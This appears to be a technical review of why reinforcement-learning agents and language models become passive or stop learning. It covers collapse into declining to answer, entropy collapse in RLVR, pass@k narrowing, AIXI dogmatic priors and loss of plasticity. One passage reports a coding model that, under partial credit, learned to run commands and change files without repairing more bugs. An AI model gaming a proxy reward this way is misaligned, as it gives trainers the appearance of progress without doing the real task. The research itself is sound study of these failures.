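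On 500 held-out questions from the easy group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. By update 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training, so it had not forgotten the answers. At the end of training, the gradient from the task was zero and the gradient from the anchor was below 0.0000000002.

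In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only and kept the anchor and the random numbers the same. The median answer probability on the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs. Penalties on hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering easy ones, as the theory predicts.

The larger Qwen2.5-7B began differently. Given the option to decline, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Its answer probability also collapsed within ten updates and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 more. Between updates 6,310 and 7,943, the model began to answer again. The median answer probability returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still declining many easy questions. In the matching control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten updates and then to 1.0.

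Under the theory, a passive model can recover with further training. While the model answers rarely, training slowly shifts its few remaining answers towards questions where answering earns points. Once those answers earn points on average, training starts to raise the tendency to answer that is shared across questions, instead of lowering it. If the confidence signal is bounded, however, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the shift required. Further training did remove much of the passivity in the 7B model, but it took roughly 600 times as many updates as the collapse. The 1.5B runs ended after 8,000 updates without recovering.

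The control makes the causal claim convincing for these models, but the experiments are narrow. Both models belong to one family, the 7B result comes from a single run, and the researchers built the question mixtures so that answering everything would lose points. They also gave each model a fixed place to choose between answering and declining, and did not test models that decline in their own words, as deployed models do.

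### Training a confidence report instead

The researchers' repair takes declining out of training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its score is

α × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The system declines only after training, when the reported confidence is below L/(1 + L).

The slope of the expected score with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(q − c), where q is the probability that the model is right. If the model would be right 95% of the time but reports a confidence of zero, the slope is 1.9, so the error produces a strong correction. Unlike p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1, this slope doesn't vanish just because c is near 0 or 1.

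Without the bonus for being right, a model could score higher by becoming reliably wrong and reporting zero confidence. A model that reports its confidence accurately would score 1 − q(1 − q) on average, where q is its chance of being right. That is 0.79 for a question it gets right 30% of the time and 1.00 for one it always gets wrong. Any bonus weight α above 1 removes this incentive, and the experiments used α = 2.

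With the 1.5B model, the share of questions on which confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model ended with confidence above the threshold on 98% of questions and accuracy of 94%. In these runs, a small added component read the confidence from the network's internal state. The method has not yet been tested with models that state their confidence in words.

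A simulation also showed that an honest scoring rule isn't enough. When all reports below the threshold earned the same score, accurate reports were still among the best available, but low reports no longer produced any gradient. The learned confidence slid to the threshold, and the system's decisions got no better and sometimes got worse. Training must also be kept out of any region where the signal is exactly zero.

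### Published runs that kept answering

Other groups have used almost the same reward without a collapse. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. With retrieved documents, Llama3.1-8B went from 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong to 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong on CRAG, a test of factual questions. It declined the remaining 24%. That share fell to 15% when the reward for declining was −0.5 and rose to 34% when it was +0.5, so the model's behavior changed gradually rather than switching suddenly to declining every question.

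*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started from the same scores but adjusted the advantage of declining according to how often the other rollouts succeeded, lowering it on questions the model usually got right. Accuracy held up, although the evidence is one run of 20 updates on 656 training questions. The adjustment works only if at least one rollout in the group attempts an answer, so it could prevent a collapse but could hardly reverse one.

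Che and colleagues see no conflict with their theory. Both groups used a penalty of 1, at which GRPO's distortion of the penalty has no effect, and answering every training question may not have lost points overall. That is plausible for the Llama model with retrieved documents, which began with more right answers than wrong ones.

It is less convincing for Qwen2.5-7B without documents, which began with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong on CRAG. If the training questions were similar, answering every question lost points there too. After training, the model was much more cautious and declined about 66% of the questions, but it still answered the rest, and its share of right answers fell only to 24.9%.

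A better explanation may be that these models could tell the questions apart. Wei and colleagues found that the models came to decline more often in groups where every attempt was wrong, and less often in groups with at least one right answer. In Che and colleagues' theory, adjusting separately for different questions in this way prevents a collapse. The models also declined in ordinary text, which Che and colleagues did not test. The penalty rule therefore doesn't always make a model stop answering, and a trainer can't tell from the reward curve alone whether it has.

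### A coding model reduced to four tokens

A task can also be so hard that training has almost nothing to learn from at first. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to repair real software bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from public code repositories. The model issued commands in a sealed environment and received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. The training set had about 280 problems, and the first run used plain GRPO without a KL anchor or an entropy bonus.

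Reward rose at first, but then the run collapsed. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens (words or pieces of words), far too few for a repair. The software kept running normally, so no crash alerted the trainer.

When nearly every attempt fails, GRPO has almost no signal to learn from because it learns only from groups with mixed scores. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, about 99.2% of groups of eight contain only failures, and one pass through 280 problems yields about two mixed groups. The single success in each gets an advantage of about +2.65, which reinforces everything in that rollout, including steps unrelated to the repair, so two such examples teach the model little about fixing software.

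This explains why the model didn't learn the task, but it doesn't fully explain the four-token outputs. Groups containing only failures would not, on their own, change the model. The reward didn't penalize failed attempts, so a four-token output and a long, serious attempt that failed both earned zero. That counts against Verma's interpretation of the short output as a safe choice that at least made nothing worse. Noisy updates from the few successes may have started the drift, and a length bias that Verma found in a later version may have added to it. With only one run, the exact cause remains uncertain.

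Verma then trained five more versions, changing the setup each time. The second added a KL anchor and a limit on the updates that reduce entropy fastest, and it did not collapse. The fourth gave partial credit for intermediate steps, which eliminated the groups where every score was zero. Training collapsed again in the fifth, at around step 20. The sixth remained stable until Verma stopped it at step 146, but its mean reward had fallen from about 0.196 to 0.181, and only about 5% of its rollouts passed any test.

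The partial credit had restored a learning signal, but much of it rewarded activity such as running commands, producing output and changing files. The model was no longer passive and did more of these things, but it didn't repair more bugs. Verma concluded that a model of this size succeeded too rarely to learn the task from test results alone, and switched to having a stronger model teach it.

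## When an agent stops exploring

An agent can also stay passive because it no longer gathers the evidence that would correct it. Suppose a trading program loses money on its first few trades in a new market and never trades there again. If the losses were bad luck, the program can't learn that without more trades. This problem is separate from fading gradients, which make a near-certain action slow to change, because it would remain even if the program could change its behaviour at once.

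### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used this "hot stove effect" to explain why people and organizations avoid risky and new options. Denrell and March showed that a learner that repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't develops this bias even without a dislike of risk or change, which is the usual explanation.

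For example, let an option pay +1 with probability 0.55 and −1 with probability 0.45, an average of +0.10, while doing nothing pays zero. A learner keeps trying the option but quits for good once its running average is negative, which happens as soon as losses outnumber wins. Let r be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.45 the learner loses its first try and quits. If it wins, it is one point ahead, and it quits only if it later falls by one point and then by another, each with probability r. Therefore

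r = 0.45 + 0.55r²

The solutions are 1 and 0.45/0.55. The smaller one is correct because the option gains on average, so the learner abandons a good option about 82% of the time. It quits after the first try in 45% of cases and after the third in another 11%.

The same learner always abandons the mirror-image option, which wins only 45% of the time. It therefore corrects its overestimates, because it keeps trying options it thinks well of, but it can stop trying an option it underestimates and never learn that it was wrong. Denrell extends the argument in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* to learners that try a seemingly worse option less often rather than abandon it. Suppose a learner tries the good option once, then nine more times after a win but only once more after a loss. Its final estimate of the option's value averages about −0.10, although the true value is +0.10.

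A more patient learner abandons good options less often but loses more on bad ones. If it quits only when losses lead by ten, it abandons the good option about 13% of the time, but it loses ten points on an option with the reverse odds, rather than the one point it would lose by quitting when losses lead by one. Denrell and March found the same trade-off for learners that adapt slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory, which try more risky and new options but also stay longer with bad ones.

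### Why ideal reasoning is not a cure

Even a learner that reasons better than the crude rule in this example can abandon a good option. Suppose it starts with equal odds that the option wins 55% or 45% of the time, updates those odds by Bayes' rule and plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.99. Its best plan is to quit once it has seen seven more losses than wins. If the option actually wins 55% of the time, the learner still abandons it with probability (0.45/0.55)^7, or about 25%. Quitting is the right decision given the evidence so far, but the learner then gets no further results that could reveal a mistake.

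Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an ideal reasoner can do much worse than this if it starts with the wrong beliefs. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced and that no real computer could run. AIXI's prior gives a starting weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate. The agent updates these weights from experience and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Every starting weight must be above zero, but the theory otherwise leaves the choice of prior largely open.

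Leike and Hutter use this freedom to construct a "dogmatic prior" for any policy π that a program can carry out, including one that does nothing. They start with an ordinary prior mixture of environments, ξ. They then add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but pays zero reward forever once it deviates. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. As long as the agent has followed π, ν has a share of 1/(1 + ε) of its beliefs. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If AIXI expects more than ε from following π, it will never deviate.

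With ε = 0.04, for example, an idle AIXI that expects an average reward of 0.05 values any deviation at no more than 0.038. It stays idle even if acting would earn the maximum reward at every step. Further experience doesn't help, because ν and ξ predict the same observations for an idle agent, which keeps their relative weights at 25 to 1.

AIXI can stop following π if it comes to expect very little reward from it, since it then has little to lose. An agent that earned nothing by idling might therefore start to act eventually. But for any chosen number of steps, Leike and Hutter can make ε small enough to keep it idle for that long. Because later rewards count for less, those steps can account for almost all of the reward that matters to the agent.

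The theorem assumes bounded rewards, finitely many actions and observations, and discount weights with a finite sum. Above all, it assumes a prior chosen to produce the result. It proves that such priors exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also doesn't describe trained networks, which have no explicit list of environments and usually sample actions from their policy, so they sometimes deviate from their most likely action. The theorem does refute the idea that enough intelligence alone frees an agent from unjustified passivity. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extended the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture.

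Leike and Hutter trace the problem to too little exploration and suggest adding an exploration component or a bias towards optimism. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were the real one. In the example, about one draw in 26 would come from the ordinary part of the prior. If the agent then deviated and received any reward, it could rule out ν completely. But if the disaster were real, the agent would lose all its future reward by deviating.

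### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model samples its words at random from a probability distribution, so no option's probability ever falls to exactly zero. But training can make the alternatives so unlikely that they hardly ever appear in a rollout. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, usually to a math or coding problem.

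Without countermeasures, entropy falls sharply early in such training, and performance then levels off. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found this pattern consistently across many runs. According to Leon Ericsson's summary (2025), the experiments covered eleven models from four families, trained with three algorithms and no KL anchor. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains.

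Cui and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the relation between the test score R and the entropy H:

R = −a·e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. Under the formula, the score reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy reaches zero. With made-up values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the score is about 33% at H = 1, 44% at H = 0.5 and 50% at H = 0. A model at H = 0.1 scores 49%, so more of the same training could add only about one percentage point. According to Ericsson's summary, constants fitted to the first 36 updates predicted the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

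Entropy falls because training mostly makes likely words more likely and unlikely words less likely. An update raises entropy when a rare word scores well or a likely word scores badly. Cui and colleagues tracked the balance between these effects through the covariance between a word's probability and the change training makes to that probability, which is proportional to the word's advantage. The covariance stayed mostly positive, so entropy kept falling. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports the same imbalance in GRPO.

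The ceiling applies to a particular way of training, not to the model itself. Cui and colleagues found that a few words account for much of the covariance, and proposed two ways to limit their effect. Clip-Cov leaves some of these words out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to these words. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method in a training library, gives average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-32B scored 45.8 with plain GRPO, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov, and the 7B model scored 38.6, 40.4 and 40.6. Once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher.

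Implementation details can also cause collapse. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the number format used in the computation, and how the training software converts numbers, affect how entropy changes. The paper proposes two methods for preserving entropy, one that adjusts the advantages and one that adjusts the limits on each update. Both beat their baselines on AIME, a US school mathematics competition, and on AppWorld, a test for agents that operate apps. They also helped models learn one task after another.

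High entropy isn't enough to make training work. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the limits on each update in GRPO and found that models did worse both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too much. An overly random model rarely produces a line of reasoning worth learning from. Verma saw something similar in attempts to train a coding model. One run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy, but its accuracy fluctuated. Another used Clip-Cov and did well early on, but still collapsed into short responses later.

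It is also uncertain how much entropy affects performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which researchers deliberately minimized entropy and still improved their models. This makes sense if a model can already produce good solutions and only needs to do so more consistently. Cui and colleagues' formula fits that process well, but this doesn't prove that every model needs high entropy to improve.

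### A shrinking set of solvable problems

A model with low entropy may score better on average and still solve fewer of the problems it is given. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average success rate is 5.5% with a single attempt (pass@1) and 96% with 256 attempts (pass@256). If training changes the two rates to 60% and 0.05%, pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@256 falls to 56% because the model now almost never solves the second problem.

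Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this reversal and concluded that RLVR gives a model no reasoning ability it lacked before training. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, then studied how the reversal happens. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks. After training with GRPO, accuracy on a single attempt rose in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but in 10 of them the trained model solved fewer problems than the starting model when both had many attempts.

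On the 2025 AIME, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt accuracy doubled from 7.0% to 14.1%, while its success rate with many attempts fell from 67.6% to 58.6%. In the most closely tracked run, pass@256 dropped below the starting model's after about 300 updates and kept falling with more training of the same kind.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the loss by interference between problems. If an update trains the model on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

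Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · K · A

Here η is the size of the update and A is the advantage of answer y. K is the dot product of the two answers' gradients, which measures how much an update that makes one answer more likely also raises the probability of the other. If K is negative, reinforcing a correct answer to one problem makes a correct answer to the other problem less likely.

To measure this, the researchers had the starting model write four answers to each training problem and tracked how later updates changed the probability of the correct ones. The updates increasingly lowered these probabilities. Across pairs of checkpoints from the same run, stronger interference went with a larger drop in pass@128. Most of the successful rollouts came from problems that the model already solved often, so these problems dominated training. The model got worse at problems it rarely solved until it had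 no successes on them to learn from, which is another case of the hot stove effect.

In one case, researchers could identify the skill a model was losing. Qwen2.5-Math models can solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in plain language. Plain language initially worked better on the training problems, but code worked better on the Minerva benchmark. Training steadily replaced code with plain language on both sets of problems. The 7B model's pass@256 on Minerva fell from 66.9% to 60.7%, even though its single-attempt accuracy rose from 11.6% to 29.4%.

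The usual safeguards didn't prevent this. The limit on each update's size controlled changes within the training batch, but changes on other problems increasingly exceeded it. The KL anchor hardly penalizes a model for letting a rare answer disappear. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and reversed the direction of the KL penalty so that it penalized forgetting. When the model had many attempts at each problem, this method beat GRPO in all 12 combinations and the starting model in nine. It lost a little single-attempt accuracy in seven. Because the researchers changed both the problems and the penalty, these results don't show how much each change contributed.

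Whether the narrowing is wasteful depends on the goal. The training reward measures average success on single attempts, and by that measure the model has improved. But a user who lets an agent try a hard problem 200 times and checks the results automatically wants at least one success, and the narrowing makes that less likely.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that under certain conditions any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. In the paper's model, a policy divides its probability among a fixed set of strategies that it uses on all problems. Training multiplies each strategy's probability by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate and τ is training time, and then rescales. The result holds if each strategy is the only one that can solve some particular problem.

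Suppose plain-language reasoning solves six problems in ten and code solves the other four. A policy that uses each half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@256 of practically 100%. If it uses plain language 99% of the time, pass@1 is 59.8% and pass@256 is 97%. At 99.9%, pass@1 is 59.98% and pass@256 is 69%. Training that moves the policy from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises pass@1 by 0.18 percentage points and lowers pass@256 by 28.

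Liu also gives exceptions. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the policy can switch to it without losing anything. The loss would also not occur if the policy could learn each problem separately. The proof assumes a fixed set of strategies, which excludes discovering a new one, so it does not rule out new abilities in general.

The same model yields a more general entropy formula that includes the one Cui and colleagues fitted as a special case. The model also predicts that entropy will rise before it falls if the best strategies start out rare. A rise in entropy may therefore be part of ordinary learning rather than a sign that the trained model will keep exploring.

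*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that training can make a model able to solve some new problems but unable to solve others it could solve before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

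Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to training on problems the model can already solve. If one rollout in eight succeeds, the estimated pass@256 is already almost 1, so further updates on that problem can't add to the set of problems the model can solve, but they can make its answers more uniform. By the end, 64% of the training weight fell on problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight, up from 16%.

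The researchers then trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Each wrong answer received a reward of −1, so training could make failed answers less likely and shift probability to untried ones. GRPO's baseline would have cancelled this signal because all eight rollouts had the same score.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) may explain why the results conflict. It found that RLVR leaves a model's internal representations largely unchanged, so the model relies on features it already has and improves mainly on easy problems. The model can learn to solve some hard problems, but it then forgets some easy ones. This forgetting hides the gain in areas where the model has trained heavily, but pass@k can rise in less familiar areas.

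Protecting old abilities and adding new ones may require different methods. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a way to preserve a model's ability to solve problems that it solved only occasionally before training. Most of the method's advantage came from preserving that ability. According to the paper, gaining the ability to solve new problems would require something else, such as a curriculum, a search procedure or help from a stronger model.

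A teacher can supply the successes that a model doesn't find on its own. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) took 128 problems that the model could not solve and used a teacher to build a graded path towards each solution. Training on these problems matched or beat GRPO training on a full set of 2,000, averaged over nine benchmarks, and pass@k on AIME improved at every k up to 256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave models guidance on problems near or beyond the limit of what they could solve, then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what they had learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The gains in both papers came from new information as well as more training.

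### Training for thousands of steps

Another possibility is that most runs are too short. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps, compared with a few hundred in a conventional run. Both pass@1 and pass@k kept rising, and the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had always failed. This is evidence against the view that RLVR can only sharpen existing abilities.

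The trainers changed several things besides the number of steps, though. They trained the model on five kinds of task instead of one. They allowed larger increases in a word's probability than decreases, which helps rare words become more likely, and discarded groups in which every rollout got the same score. They switched a length penalty on and off, for example on for 100 updates and then off for 500. Every 200 to 500 steps, or when progress stalled, they replaced the KL anchor's reference model with the current model.

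Resetting the reference lets the model move further from its starting point than a fixed reference would. If the trainer trains to the optimum, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and trains to the optimum again, the multiplier on each output's relative probability rises from e^(reward/β) to e^(2 × reward/β). Resets therefore remove an obstacle to progress, but they would also let a harmful drift continue. NVIDIA's account doesn't separate the effect of the resets from the effects of the other changes.

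Eventually this recipe stopped working too. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training the 3,000-step model both with the old recipe, which used 16 rollouts per problem, and with 512 rollouts per problem. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports a longer run with 512 rollouts. The table gives the scores on mathematics, coding and Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning tasks.

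| Extra steps after 3,000 | Rollouts per problem | Hours | Mathematics | Coding | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 225 | 16 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 535 | 16 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 134 | 512 | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 419 | 512 | 394 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

With 16 rollouts, the model made small gains and then mostly stopped improving, although its coding score still rose slowly. With 512 rollouts, it improved on all three scores in less time. Because the same network started learning again, a loss of plasticity was probably not the main cause of the plateau.

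Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to correct answers that the rollouts miss. When training raises the probability of the correct answers it has sampled, correct answers it hasn't sampled may lose probability, because the total must stay at 1. An answer with a probability of 1% has about an 85% chance of never appearing in 16 rollouts, but only about a 0.6% chance of never appearing in 512. In a simulation with enough samples, every correct choice gained probability.

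The comparison isn't a pure test of this explanation. The 512-rollout run used 128 problems per step instead of 512, but each batch was still eight times as large, and the researchers raised the learning rate to match. The larger groups also used the hardware more efficiently, so the model produced about twice as many samples per second. The gains were also modest. After about 140 hours of training, the advantage in pass@1 was 0.33 percentage points in a test on more than 10,000 problem instances, and on a few benchmarks neither recipe brought consistent gains.

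### Agents that repeat themselves

An agent that works over many turns can also stop exploring within a single task. It may try an impossible action, get an error and repeat the action until it runs out of steps. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, studied such loops in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They applied a penalty of one fortieth of the reward for success whenever a step produced an observation the agent had already seen in that attempt.

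They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same settings, one with the penalty and one without. After 100 training steps, they tested both in unfamiliar rooms. Without the penalty, 62% of the agent's steps repeated an earlier observation. With it, the figure was 37%. The agent trained with the penalty also found the object it was looking for in 86% of attempts, compared with 65% for the other agent, and completed more tasks. During training, it began to explore more widely before its success rate improved, which fits the idea that exploration gave it better examples to learn from.

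Ordinary reward training left much of the looping in place, and a small change to the reward removed a good part of it. How well the change works depends on the task. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Dupty and colleagues' agent had only a slightly lower rate of repetitive steps than an agent trained by another recent method, at 41% against 43%. The penalty could also do harm when repetition is useful. An agent that has to check the same page until a delivery arrives would lose reward each time the page was unchanged, and might learn to stop checking.

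## When a network loses the ability to learn

An agent that has stopped exploring lacks the experience that would correct it, but other agents have that experience and still fail to improve because their networks can no longer learn from it. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) separated these two problems in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, updating its network nine times for every step it took instead of the usual once, and it ran badly. They then gave all of its recorded experience to a new copy with random weights, and the new copy's score quickly approached the best possible. The experience was good enough to learn from, so training must have damaged the first network's ability to use it.

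### How researchers measure the loss

The direct test for loss of plasticity is to give a trained network and a freshly initialized one the same new task and the same amount of training. The result depends on what the researcher compares. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) points out that some studies compare learning speed and others final performance. Suppose a trained network starts a new task with an error of 0.20, because some of its knowledge carries over, and ends at 0.15. A fresh network starts at 1.00 and also ends at 0.15. Their final performance is equal, but the trained network reduced its error by 25% and the fresh one by 85%.

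*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes between a network that can't fit its new training data at all and one that fits them perfectly but does worse than a fresh network on examples it hasn't seen.

Researchers also look for signs of the problem inside the network, which consists of layers of units that each output a number. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) drew attention to units that have almost stopped responding. To find them, researchers give each unit the score

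average size of the unit's output / average size across its layer

and count the unit as dormant if its score is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, a unit that averages 0.004 in a layer that averages 0.5 scores 0.008 and counts as dormant.

The rank of the features is the number of independent patterns in the units' outputs. If 500 units always rise and fall together, the rank is one, and the layer carries no more information than a single unit. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, count how many patterns it takes to make up 99% of the total. They also track the average size of the weights, which often grows as a network loses plasticity.

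These internal measures can mislead. Wang and colleagues built a small network whose features have rank n − 2 on n inputs (98 on 100 inputs, for example) and gave it a task that depends entirely on the patterns missing from those features. The gradient is exactly zero, so the network learns nothing at any learning rate. A wide enough network with random weights would very probably remove almost all of the error in one step. The example is artificial, so it doesn't show how often rank misleads in practice. To predict whether a network can learn a new task, Wang and colleagues prefer to measure how strong and consistent the gradient is on that task. In two tests without reinforcement learning, this measure was more reliable than the older ones at ranking saved networks by their ability to learn.

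### From early overfitting to a robot that cannot walk

The primacy bias is a tendency to overfit to early experience in a way that harms later learning. Many agents are prone to it because they keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and train on it repeatedly. The oldest experiences have been in the buffer longest, so the agent trains on them most often. A badly trained agent also collects worse experience, which makes recovery harder.

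In an extreme test, Nikishin and colleagues let the four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, updated its network 100,000 times on those steps, and then trained it normally. After almost a million new steps, the robot still hadn't recovered.

One remedy is to reset the last layers of the network at regular intervals, or the whole network if it is small, while keeping the replay buffer of past experience. Resets raised the average score of one Atari-playing agent from 0.380 to 0.478. On tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies, they raised the score of soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method, from 501 to 656. Performance dropped after each reset, but it recovered within a few thousand steps on a running task that the agent had already mastered, and it rose above its earlier level on harder tasks. Emptying the buffer as well did serious harm, because the reset network then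 had little to relearn from.

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that the number of dormant units grew during training, both in Atari agents and in agents that controlled simulated bodies. Removing these units from the body-control networks did not change performance, so the units were contributing little. The paper's remedy, ReDo, gives dormant units new random weights. On the body-control tasks, it preserved performance but did not improve it, while full resets and a penalty on large weights usually made performance worse. The researchers suspected that losing some units did no harm because the networks were larger than these tasks required.

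Dohare and colleagues then showed how far the decline can go over very long training. In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses, then two other kinds, and so on for thousands of tasks of equal difficulty. For each task it made 250 passes through 1,200 images. On early tasks it classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

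In another experiment, a network learned to recognize five kinds of object, then five more at a time until it had 100. It kept training on the old kinds too, so forgetting could not explain a decline. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 kinds it began to lose plasticity, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

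The experiment closest to the question of passive agents used a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant", which was rewarded for moving forwards efficiently. Dohare and colleagues trained it with PPO for 50 million steps on a floor with constant friction. The robot's performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps it was failing in every attempt. Most of the network's units had become dormant, the rank of its features had fallen sharply, and its weights had kept growing.

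The ant wasn't idle, since an attempt ended early when it jumped too high instead of moving forwards. Neither a badly chosen reward nor a lack of successful examples explains why the decline began, because the task hadn't changed and the ant had already learned to walk. Ordinary optimization lowered the score it was supposed to raise, and more of the same training didn't repair the damage. This is stronger evidence against the claim that training eliminates waste than an agent that idles because idling is rewarded, since the ant's failure was wasteful by the training reward itself.

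### Proposed mechanisms

Researchers haven't established a single cause. *AltNet* notes that every internal sign researchers have proposed as an explanation has counterexamples. Several mechanisms are still plausible, and more than one may operate in the same network.

Dormant units can stay dormant even as training continues. Many networks use units that add up their inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. When the sum is negative, a small change to the unit's incoming weights doesn't change its output, so the gradient for those weights is zero. If the sum is negative for every input to the network, training can't reactivate the unit directly, and it keeps outputting zero unless changes in earlier layers happen to make the sum positive again.

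Large weights slow learning even when every unit is active. In a network with normalization layers, which rescale the units' outputs, doubling all the weights may leave the final output unchanged. An update of a given size then has less effect because it is smaller relative to the weights. Lyle and colleagues express this as an effective learning rate:

- η / ‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent
- η / ‖θ‖ for optimizers such as Adam, which standardize the size of updates

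Here η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights triple in size, learning becomes nine times slower with plain gradient descent and three times slower with Adam. These formulas are exact only if rescaling the weights has no effect on the output, but the same tendency appears in other networks.

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory with two more mechanisms. The first is a loss of rank in the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that shows how much an update on one input changes the output on another. If the matrix loses rank, small updates can't produce some combinations of outputs. A large network with random weights almost certainly starts with full rank. But reinforcement learning keeps changing the problem and starts each new round from the weights the last round produced, so full rank is no longer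 assured.

The other mechanism is dilution. Suppose a network has fully fitted its first k − 1 attempts at a task, so their gradient is zero. Attempt k then makes up 1/k of the replay buffer, and the gradient is 1/k of what attempt k would produce alone. The tenth attempt has 10% of its full effect and the thousandth has 0.1%. This is exact only for the last step of an attempt, because at earlier steps the agent's changing estimates of future reward also contribute to the gradient.

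To counteract dilution, Wu and colleagues train more often on recent experience. Their method, sample weight decay, gives each stored step the weight

max(w_min, 1 − age / T)

If T is one million steps, an experience 250,000 steps old has a weight of 0.75, and w_min keeps the weights of the oldest experiences above zero. Scores rose by 13.7% to 30.1% across several algorithms and sets of tasks. On a humanoid running task, the researchers also tried giving older experience more weight. Gradients became smaller and the agent did worse than with equal weights, which supports the explanation.

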